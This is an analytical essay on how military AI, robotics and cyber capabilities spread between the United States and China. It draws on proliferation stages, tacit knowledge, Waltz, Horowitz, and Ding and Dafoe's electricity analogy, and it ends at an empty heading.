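# How AI, robotics and cyber technologies spread between the United States and China: ways of acquiring them, international governance and the balance of power

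## What it means for a military technology to spread between rivals

A military technology spreads when a second state gains access to it, adopts it and fits it into its armed forces. Scholars have studied this process most closely for nuclear weapons, which a handful of states hold and most others have promised not to build. Robotics, artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities raise the same questions under more unusual conditions, because the two states that matter most, the United States and China, are rivals whose companies trade with each other, whose scientists read each other's work and whose laboratories hire from overlapping pools of people. Each government tries to deny the other military advantages, and their intelligence services steal from each other.

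An explanation of how military technology spreads between the United States and China has to cover both fast and slow cases. Some capabilities spread within months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best models anywhere. Stealth fighters have taken far longer. *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery 2020) examines China's effort to match the American F-22. Chinese engineers had data from cyber espionage, help from Russia and Israel, know-how from foreign investment, and sample fighters to take apart, but as of 2020 their J-20 still had worse stealth, engines and avionics.

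### Four stages

Proliferation is the kind of spread in which a military capability reaches a state that lacked it, as when a country acquires its first armed drone. If a country that already flies armed drones buys better cameras for them, technology has spread but has not proliferated.

Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In the access stage, new users get hold of the technology as a device, a set of drawings or a file. (Montgomery calls this stage "diffusion", a word that many scholars use for the whole process.) Export controls, computer security, sabotage, closer monitoring and regulation can block access. Turkey was blocked at this stage from getting the F-35 fighter, because the United States refused to supply it after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system.

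Adoption begins when the recipient puts the technology into production or wide use, and many of the problems start here. New owners can easily make mistakes with a complicated device and struggle to work out what went wrong. Having the drawings does not give them the designers' skills, and local industry may lack the metals, precision tools or engineers that the designers relied on. Libya, for example, bought parts from a Pakistani network for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but did little more than unpack a few of them.

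A state that can produce a technology may still fail to integrate it, which means rebuilding its forces around it. Complex systems are hard to rearrange, and officers often resist change. Badly run programmes waste effort, and some governments have no strong reason to try. South Africa built nuclear weapons but never integrated them into its military to any significant extent. The project had begun partly as a by-product of mining, and South African leaders faced no clear threat that the weapons would counter.

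In the last stage, stabilisation, other states counter a capability that a state has already acquired by strengthening norms, building confidence, agreeing on arms control or finding ways to show that a technology serves civilian ends. After Iran got its centrifuges running, for example, foreign agencies used their knowledge of the design to sabotage them, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus, and foreign governments had a small programme left to negotiate over.

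Success at one stage can do harm at the next. Montgomery's main example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, for Pakistan's bomb programme, and whose network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that Khan slowed proliferation, contrary to the common view that he sped it up. Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, and the plans had gaps and errors and did not explain the designers' choices of materials and tolerances. Montgomery cites an estimate by the researcher Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler type at home took two on average. All the customers needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies could track their orders. North Korea did better than the others because it picked a superior design and soon made the parts itself,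 but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed little to Khan.

Montgomery infers that newer technologies, including AI, will probably have a small net effect on nuclear proliferation because they face obstacles and countermeasures at every stage. The stages apply well to the United States and China, but the pessimism about recipients may not. Libya had little industry and sought a technology restricted by a strict treaty regime. China, by contrast, manufactures on an enormous scale, trains its own engineers, and has signed no treaty that limits AI models or cyber weapons.

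### Know-how, capacity and dual use

Khan's drawings lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files (as defined in a quotation in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they studied the bomb's history and its designers' recollections and concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the weapon.

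An article in The Independent illustrates the importance of tacit knowledge with the development of the atomic bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller to stay away from the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing a bomb would not be challenging enough. The work took thousands of people, many of whom spent their time on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Still, the need for tacit knowledge only delays a determined recipient. North Korean engineers acquired it by modifying and rebuilding what they imported.

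How quickly a recipient can do that depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to understand, reproduce and improve what it has acquired. The idea comes from the study of companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that it rests largely on what the firm already knows. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language. A firm's own research therefore also helps it understand research done elsewhere. The same applies to countries, so the more AI research Chinese laboratories do, the more they can learn from an American paper.

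Montgomery includes money and organisational flexibility under the same heading. It helps to treat them as a separate category, adoption capacity, meaning what a military needs to put an innovation to use, since a country can have brilliant engineers and an army that resists change.

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American soldiers duct-taped commercial Garmin satellite navigation receivers to their dashboards to find their way across the desert. A general-purpose technology, which Montgomery calls an "enabling" one, has uses across many sectors and speeds up innovation, as steam engines and semiconductors did. Many dual-use goods are not general-purpose; a special steel that suits both centrifuges and aircraft parts does not change how people invent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports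 that the political scientist Michael Horowitz considers AI a general-purpose technology and thinks it could favour first movers and the states that can integrate it at scale. Wide civilian demand also tends to lower prices, which makes access easier for everyone, including rival militaries.

### What has to move

For robotics to spread, either the parts or the ability to make them must move between countries. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists a robot's components as sensors, control systems, structural materials, a power source, and computing fast enough to react in real time. The control software can cross a border in seconds, but a factory with its suppliers and skilled workers cannot, and manufacturing capacity may decide a war. A 2026 RAND assessment, cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggests that cheaper and more capable uncrewed systems could favour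 the industrial powers able to build them in quantity, though it expects sophisticated platforms to remain important.

Robot makers also need training data, which is still scarce, and collecting more requires running robots. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, which are words or word fragments. The largest robot datasets in Stanford University's comparison hold about a million episodes, each a record of what one robot sensed and did during one task.

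The components of AI spread at very different speeds. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a few manufacturers make. Training data and methods circulate through papers, code and commercial contracts. Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, are stored in a file that anyone can download once it is published. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes from these differences that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

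Researchers carry much of the knowledge that published papers leave out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, and argues that non-disclosure agreements do little to keep tacit expertise from spreading when researchers change jobs. Such movement explains only part of China's capability. More than half of the leading researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough language model had studied and trained entirely in China, according to a Hoover Institution study cited by Stanford University. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a US-derived part, which includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, the training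 of one model on the outputs of another.

Cyber capabilities can spread between rivals with almost nothing physical changing hands. The best-known component is the exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. An exploit is trivial to copy, but it loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. An attacker also needs tools to stay in a network and extract data, operators who can use those tools without being detected, and access to the particular target. The exploit and the tools are files, but the operators' skill is largely tacit. Access to one target is often no use against another. Whoever wrote Stuxnet had to know how Iran's centrifuges worked, and that knowledge would not have given them access to a US power station. Rivals can also use cyber capabilities to acquire other technologies. Montgomery cites one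 estimate that China had stolen about 50 terabytes of data from the United States.

### What the usual counts measure

Analysts often measure the spread of military technology by counting patents or weapons, but these counts capture different stages. Patents record inventions before anyone has built them in quantity, and are most useful as evidence of a country's absorptive capacity. Weapons inventories record adoption, but not whether a military has integrated what it adopted. An inventory of South Africa's arsenal, for example, would have listed its nuclear bombs without showing that it had failed to integrate them. The same problem arises when counting F-35s among allies. The aircraft's designers meant it to share data with a range of other American systems, so a buyer without those systems is counted as having the F-35 but lacks some of its capability.

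Benchmark scores measure how well an AI model performs on tests. They provide little evidence of an army's capabilities and do not show how the laboratory achieved the scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. These figures come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, a think tank that wants action against distillation. SCSP concedes that such data cannot show how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from copying.

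Insiders also disagree about why the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their comments appear in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, for which journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

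Estimating what the recipient would have managed alone is harder than any of these counts. China first planned a plutonium bomb, then switched to enriched uranium after the Soviet Union offered help. According to one analysis that Montgomery cites, China could have tested its own plutonium bomb at around the same time as its uranium bomb. Soviet technology clearly reached China, but it may not have helped China get the bomb any sooner.

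### The United States and China since 1989

In the 1980s, when the United States and China shared the Soviet Union as an adversary, the United States sold China a modest amount of military equipment. Washington ended those sales after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and it has not resumed them. The technology and knowledge that Americans willingly transferred after that were civilian, at least officially. Commercial and scientific ties kept growing as American companies moved production to China, Chinese students enrolled in American graduate programmes in large numbers, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Beijing used its foreign ownership rules to steer investors into partnerships with local firms, which Montgomery describes as a way to capture as much knowledge and technology as possible.

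China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between the civilian economy and the defence sector, so that companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 became chair of a new commission to direct it. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) attributes the same practice to Russia. The Pentagon also seeks out commercial firms, through bodies such as its Defense Innovation Unit, but an American company can decline a contract far more easily than a Chinese one can. Fusion makes it easier for a civilian technology to reach the Chinese military, but it doesn't guarantee that officers will integrate the technology well enough to make it useful.

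Both governments have restricted the spread of technology since about 2018. That year Congress widened the US government's powers over exports of emerging technologies and over foreign investment, and China passed its own export control law in 2020. Both also encourage some kinds of spread. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes Washington promoting American AI within a preferred circle of countries while cutting competitors off further up the supply chain. Beijing regulates public AI services at home and calls for open-source communities across borders. In November 2026 the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unchanged.

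### A claim in four parts

No single theory fully explains how military technology spreads between rivals, but work on military innovation, technology transfer and arms control can be combined into the claim that spread depends on the technology itself, how the recipient acquires it, what the recipient can do with it, and whether any shared rule restrains it. No one text in those fields makes this combined claim, so each part needs a test that it could fail.

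If the nature of a technology affects how fast it spreads, hardware that requires a lot of tacit knowledge should spread more slowly than software and published methods between the same two countries in the same years. The history of encryption is consistent with this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. If jet engines and model weights took equally long to spread, given equal effort, that would be evidence against this explanation.

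A state can make a technology at home, acquire it with the holder's consent, or take it without consent. If the route matters, similar recipients should get the same technology at different speeds, or in different condition, depending on which route they use. Khan's network is evidence against this, because Iran, Libya and North Korea all drew on it with very different results. Montgomery concludes that a state's approach to adoption seems to set the pace more than its method of acquisition does, but also holds that espionage cannot transfer tacit knowledge and that visiting teams of experts transfer it best. The route may therefore matter mainly because it affects how much know-how comes with the hardware. This weaker claim would also be wrong if states got equally good results from stolen drawings and from years of joint production.

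The claim that the spread of a technology depends on the recipient's capacity would be wrong if states with weak industries and rigid militaries fielded what they acquired as fast as capable states. This is hard to test by comparing the United States with China, because both rank high on nearly every measure of capacity. Most of the useful comparisons are within each country, between fields where its engineers had long experience and fields where they were starting out.

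The effect of shared rules is the hardest part to test. A governance regime is a set of rules that several states accept, so American chip controls, which China has never accepted, do not qualify. The obvious test is to compare two technologies that are alike except that a regime covers only one of them. Equal spread would count against the claim that the regime limits spread. Equal restraint would too, because it would suggest that governments had held back for their own reasons. Governments also find it easiest to give up weapons they did not much want, so a treaty deserves credit only where a state wanted the weapon and could have acquired it but did not.

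## Why rival powers adopt each other's technologies, and what adoption takes

A state's ability to use a technology matters only if the state wants it. The best-known explanation of why states want what their rivals have comes from *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argues that because no authority above states can protect them, each has to look after itself. All governments want their states to survive, and a state that falls too far behind in military strength risks coercion or conquest. Leaders can also see whose armies win. Waltz concludes that competing states will imitate the military methods of the most capable state, so their weapons and even their strategies will grow alike. For example, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, governments across Europe and in Japan copied its general staff. According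 to lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare, such states come to resemble one another more in conduct than in culture, regime or history.

The argument that rival powers adopt each other's methods depends mostly on leaders noticing a threat and choosing to copy. Competition could also produce imitation even when some leaders reason badly, because states that ignore successful methods should lose, leaving mostly imitators. But great powers rarely disappear, and a state can lag for decades and still survive, so this kind of selection works slowly if it works at all.

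João Resende-Santos, who studied the armies of Argentina, Brazil and Chile between 1870 and 1930, made the argument more precise. He counts only voluntary copying as emulation and expects its speed and extent to vary with the threat a state faces. States copy the army with the best record in war, which may belong to a distant country with no part in their quarrels rather than to a rival. Chile hired a German officer to reform its army in the 1880s, Argentina turned to German advisers as its rivalry with Chile grew, and Brazil brought in a French mission after France and its allies won the First World War. Similarly, the Chinese and American militaries have both studied the war in Ukraine, in which neither is fighting.

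Many states that faced serious threats still failed to imitate stronger rivals. In the late nineteenth century, China and Japan both confronted Western powers with better weapons. Japan rebuilt its army and the state that paid for it. China's Qing dynasty bought modern German-built battleships but never created a unified navy, and Japan defeated China in 1894–95. Some of Waltz's followers account for such failures by adding domestic politics to his theory. In their version, threats give a government an incentive to imitate, but it can do so only if its institutions, often helped by nationalism or ideology, let it raise money and recruit people.

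States can also counter an innovation, form alliances or shift towards neutrality instead of adopting it, according to Horowitz's doctoral dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*. China has both countered and adopted the aircraft carrier, building missiles to sink American carriers while building its own. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) cites the China specialist Elsa Kania, who expects the Chinese military to keep looking for "trump card" weapons against American strengths as it takes up AI. Waltz's theory explains why Beijing feels pressure to respond to American AI, but not which response it will choose.

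### Whether competition speeds adoption

If Waltz is right, states should adopt technology faster when competition between them is fiercer. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and its arrival usually hurts someone at home. They argue that existing industries therefore lobby the government to keep it out, and that a government with little to fear from other states can give in at little risk.

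In their formal model, a government chooses how much support, *s*, to give a new technology. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength the model draws at random from between −γ and γ. If the two sides are close in strength, both escalate, and the country's chance of winning rises with *s*. Otherwise, the weaker one backs down. The greater the losses from fighting, the closer the two must be in strength before both will risk it.

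Supporting the technology is worthwhile when it changes the outcome of a dispute. That is more likely when possible opponents cluster near the country's own strength (a small γ) than when most are far stronger or far weaker. Milner and Solstad call the ratio τ = *p*/γ the competitiveness of the international system, and prove that government support for technology rises with it. Lobbying reinforces the effect. The firms that would lose from the technology also want the country to win its disputes, so they gain less from blocking the technology as τ rises.

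Milner and Solstad measure competition with a standard index of how concentrated power is, based on each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index is 0 if every state has an equal share and 1 if one state has everything. They measure adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway. They stop counting a technology once it is outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrives does not count as falling behind.

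Countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated. A drop of one standard deviation in the index of concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in adoption from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the faster rate, a country's use of a technology doubles in 12 to 13 years instead of about 16. The relationship was about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which seem least useful in a conflict.

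This estimate is less precise than its 82,567 observations suggest, because the index has only one value per year for the whole world. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with a single observation for each of 188 years. They found an effect of similar size, though it shrank by about a third when they accounted for the world's average level of democracy. They also found that changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This supports their view that concentration affects adoption, but it does not rule out a third factor that affects both.

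Sweden's case shows the motive more directly. When the Crimean War broke out in 1853, its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for over 25 years. Legislators already knew that railways could move troops, but the war made defence more urgent, and the state soon began building. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

Milner and Solstad set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not the behaviour of particular countries, so none of this shows that China copies the United States or the reverse. They also suspect that the theory fits less well for the most advanced technology, such as chipmaking machines, and for critical military systems, such as missile guidance. When only a few powerful states hold a technology, they can more easily agree to keep it from others, so strong demand in Beijing or Washington may do little to speed adoption.

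### Money and organisation

A state may want a weapon and still be unable to put it into service. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity. It depends on unit cost and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology, since a military can then share the cost with other customers.

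Horowitz calls an organisation's ability to change its organisational capital. Nobody can observe it directly, so Horowitz looks for signs of it. Militaries should have more of it if they spend heavily on experiments and define their main task broadly, and less as they age and their officers build careers around existing ways of fighting. An army that defines its main task as winning battles can replace cavalry with tanks more easily than one that defines it as maintaining cavalry.

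Combining the two requirements gives four predictions about how an innovation will spread.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Expected spread | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow, with few adopters; other states counter it or seek allies | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Mostly to rich states | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Mostly to new or flexible organisations | Suicide terrorism |
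| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Military searchlights |

Adopting aircraft carriers took organizational change as well as money. Britain built the first ship with a full-length flight deck, but Japan and the United States did more to turn carriers into a navy's main striking force. That required admirals who had spent their careers on battleships to give aviators a leading role. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union chose to threaten American carriers with submarines and missile-armed bombers instead of building comparable carriers.

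Nuclear weapons are expensive, but an air force that already flies bombers can carry them without restructuring. They don't fully fit Horowitz's prediction, because North Korea built them despite being poor. This suggests that a government can make up for a small economy by sacrificing other things.

Suicide attacks need very little money, but a group that uses them has to recruit and train people quite differently. Older organisations such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland did not adopt them, while many younger ones did. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, object that Horowitz measures a group's flexibility by its age. They argue that size is the better measure, based on the management research from which the theory borrows. The choice matters less for the United States and China, whose armed forces are both old and very large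 and should find change hard on either measure.

Searchlights were both cheap and easy to absorb, a combination missing from the long case studies in Horowitz's book. They helped sentries do a job they already had and threatened nobody's rank. Ding and Dafoe describe how French forces used them to reveal Prussian troops during the siege of Paris, after which other countries quickly adopted the technology.

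### Placing AI, drones and cyber units

Military AI is hard to place in this grid. Ding and Dafoe quote a 2018 article in which Horowitz reasoned that if commercial firms keep leading AI development, and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones, the technology could reach militaries around the world quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China. AI would then sit near the corner for technologies that are cheap and easy to adopt. This was one of several scenarios. Horowitz also noted that the most important uses might come only from military research, or that computing might cost too much for all but the richest countries.

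Ding and Dafoe dispute the premise that "military AI technology" is one innovation with one set of requirements. A language model that summarises reports costs a military little once somebody else has trained it, especially if the developer has published the weights, and it doesn't require changes to the chain of command. Software that recommends targets to several services may use a similar model, but the services must share data, agree on who can approve a strike and retrain staff officers. It makes more sense to assess the requirements of each application separately.

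Different kinds of drones also fall in different parts of the grid. A unit can buy small quadcopters and learn to fly them in weeks. A large armed drone that flies by satellite link needs ground stations, bandwidth, maintenance crews and analysts to watch the video. Scholars disagree about how much the need for this support limits which countries can use drones well.

Cyber units need little equipment compared with a navy, but they depend on skilled operators whom private firms also want to hire, and on commanders who know what to ask of them. This suggests that cyber forces are cheap to equip but hard to organise. China's repeated reorganisations are consistent with this. It put its cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, then abolished that force in April 2024 and set up a separate Cyberspace Force. Criminal gangs can carry out damaging attacks with hardly any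 organisation because they can choose the most weakly defended victims, whereas a military may have to get into a particular network and strike at a particular hour.

### Which countries acquire drones

The best statistical evidence on whether demand or capacity matters more comes from research on drones. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data set on which countries acquire drones and used it to compare the two explanations. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, which is consistent with Waltz's argument. Technological capacity strongly predicted which of them obtained the most advanced models.

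Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mixed features of the two. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different incentives. An elected leader may want to avoid casualties, for example, while an autocrat may prefer a weapon that a few loyal people can control.

Later data changed this last finding. *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracks the spread of armed drones year by year from 1994 to 2019. The type of government made no significant difference until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to get for governments with few other suppliers. They also found that states seeking status, a motive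 that has little to do with survival, were more likely to pursue armed drones.

Other things also changed around 2011, including the outbreak of wars after the Arab uprisings, so the date alone does not prove that Chinese sales were responsible. Transfer records do support the view that supply mattered. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, identified 84 transfers of military drones to African countries since 1995, 51 of them since the start of 2020. Many of these were armed Turkish Bayraktar TB2s. CNAS attributes a dramatic increase in armed drone transfers worldwide to China and Turkey, while the United States rarely exported its own.

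These studies are more useful for understanding the great powers' customers than the great powers. The United States and China both have the motive and the capacity to build drones, so neither factor distinguishes them. However, the sudden effect of Chinese exports shows that a buyer's own capacity matters less when a willing seller supplies a finished system.

### Wide use and first invention

Counting who has an AI model or a drone doesn't measure how widely they use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than who invented it, at least for general-purpose technologies. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to make breakthroughs from its "diffusion capacity", the ability to spread them through its economy.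 Analysts overrated Soviet science after the Second World War because they looked mainly at breakthroughs, and Ding thought analysts were making the same mistake about China.

Ding's broadest evidence comes from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. Ding sorted these into two groups. On indicators of breakthroughs, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8, close to the American average of 11.9. On indicators of wide use, such as links between universities and businesses, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Ding calls this gap in China's performance a "diffusion deficit".

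The United States also led on more specific measures. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the share in China. The United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, compared with 29 in China. American researchers also wrote more than twice as many AI papers co-authored by people at universities and companies.

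Some of these measures are less reliable than they look. A university with one published AI researcher may train far fewer engineers to use existing tools than a university with none. The figures are also old. Ding described Chinese businesses as slow to adopt industrial robots, but the International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots for every 10,000 Chinese factory workers in 2023, more than in Germany or Japan and far more than the 295 in the United States.

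Ding also told the senators that China trailed by years rather than months in large language models. That judgement soon became outdated, as CAISI has estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The smaller gap is still compatible with a deficit in use. If Chinese laboratories have nearly caught up while ordinary Chinese firms still struggle to apply the laboratories' models, that deficit has grown.

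Ding warned that the argument applies mainly to economic growth and that breakthroughs may deserve priority in judging military power. Part of the argument still applies to military power, because an advanced system may take many years to reach the rest of the force, even after the first unit to receive it has shown what it can do.

### Electricity as a model for military AI

Ding and Dafoe use electricity to estimate how many years a general-purpose technology takes to have its full effect. Such a technology has many uses, but they also stress that it has room for continual improvement and depends on changes in other technologies. Factories gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work around that. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full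 effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to change armed forces more through many modest improvements and higher industrial output than through any decisive weapon. Electricity gave navies better communications, lighting and gun control, rather than the army-destroying rays that popular writers imagined around 1900. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who did much to bring electricity into the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

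Military electrification was also slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because captains did not want orders from shore while at sea. The delay was organisational, as we would expect from Horowitz's theory.

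Ding and Dafoe also argue that how much a military benefits from a general-purpose technology depends on its country's civilian industry. Civilians find far more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so the military relies on civilian industry for engineers, equipment and ideas. They compare Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not replace them when the war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. German commanders read Russian marching orders sent without proper encryption, and their troops took about 100,000 prisoners.

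Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap even if electricity played no special role. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which had few civilian uses and needed a narrower group of specialists. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some as good as any abroad, so it could adopt some new technologies despite its backward economy. The comparison is imperfect because submarines ran partly on electricity and Russia depended on Germany for their engines. It also covers only one pair of countries.

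The United States and China both have large AI industries, and China has the larger manufacturing base, so neither resembles the Russia of 1914. The closest parallel to Russia's transformers is China's reliance on foreign advanced chips, which a rival can cut off. Ding and the researcher Jenny Xiao found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips, though those figures date from early 2023.

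If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this date tentatively and cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity. The wait may also be shorter because a military can deliver AI software over computers and networks it already owns, whereas an electrified factory needed new wiring, motors and often a new building. Having this equipment does not, however, shorten the time a military needs to change its organisation.

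### AI in service in 2025 and 2026

The American record since 2025 shows how far apart those two parts can be. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the Pentagon reported more than a million users. Electricity spread through militaries far more slowly. In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called for the department's users to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

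Most of those users can do their old jobs somewhat faster, which is useful but does not change how the force fights. The military has adopted autonomous weapons more slowly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, so money does not seem to be the only constraint.

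The Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets, comes closer to integration. The project began in 2017, and in 2024 American forces used Maven's algorithms to help identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Seven years from launch to acknowledged use in strikes is slow for software but much faster than the spread of military radio. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with the software company Palantir to about $1.3 billion.

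China publishes no comparable AI budget, so outsiders rely heavily on procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 different organisations. State-owned defence companies were prominent, but so were universities and younger private firms. Ding and Dafoe consider this kind of broad connection to industry decisive, and the finding counts against the idea that China's military is limited to a narrow base of suppliers.

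A contract notice records an order, but not whether the system worked or officers used it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from the same Georgetown centre, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles in which military writers describe serious obstacles, such as poor data, vulnerable networks and doubts about whether commanders could trust AI systems. Writers who want larger budgets have reason to stress such problems, but American officers raise many of the same ones.

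Organisational change in China is even harder to interpret. China abolished its Strategic Support Force after little more than eight years, which might show that its military is willing to discard what fails or that it cannot settle on a structure. Xi Jinping has also removed many senior officers for corruption and disloyalty, including He Weidong, a vice-chair of the commission that commands the armed forces, in October 2025. Purges can get rid of commanders who resist new methods. But they also give the remaining officers a reason to avoid experiments that might fail, and Horowitz treats experimentation as a main source of organisational capital.

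American forces have tested their targeting software in combat, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese officers have to learn from exercises and from other countries' wars, and may not find out how well their AI systems work together until they have to use them in a war.

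## Making, transacting and taking: three ways to acquire a technology

A government that wants a technology its rival holds can pay its own engineers to develop it, get it from the holder by agreement, or take it. Kennedy and Lim (2018), in *The innovation imperative*, call these making, transacting and taking. They focus on rising states, which can grow for a while on borrowed methods but eventually need to innovate. They argue that each mode harms the leading state in a different way and so provokes a different response.

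When Chinese engineers develop a better battery or missile at home, the United States may lose customers or a military advantage, but no one has broken a contract or a law. The United States can respond by investing more itself, as Congress did in 2022 by subsidising American chip factories, or by denying China something its engineers need, as the export controls on advanced chips do.

A sale or joint venture usually benefits the American company that agrees to it, while any military disadvantage affects the whole country. The American government therefore has to restrain its own companies as well as Chinese ones, and the companies lobby against the restrictions. Theft happens without the owner's consent or any payment, so the government can treat it as a crime. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The next year Barack Obama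 and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

Governments do not always respond to each mode separately. The investigation that led to American tariffs on China in 2018 covered forced partnerships, licensing rules, state-backed investment and hacking, and the tariffs applied to Chinese exporters whether or not they had stolen anything. In that case, the modes explain Washington's complaints better than its response.

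Technology also moves from China to the United States by agreement. Ford, for example, licenses battery technology from the Chinese company CATL for a plant in Michigan, and some members of Congress have objected to the deal on security grounds.

### Buy, beg, steal or copy

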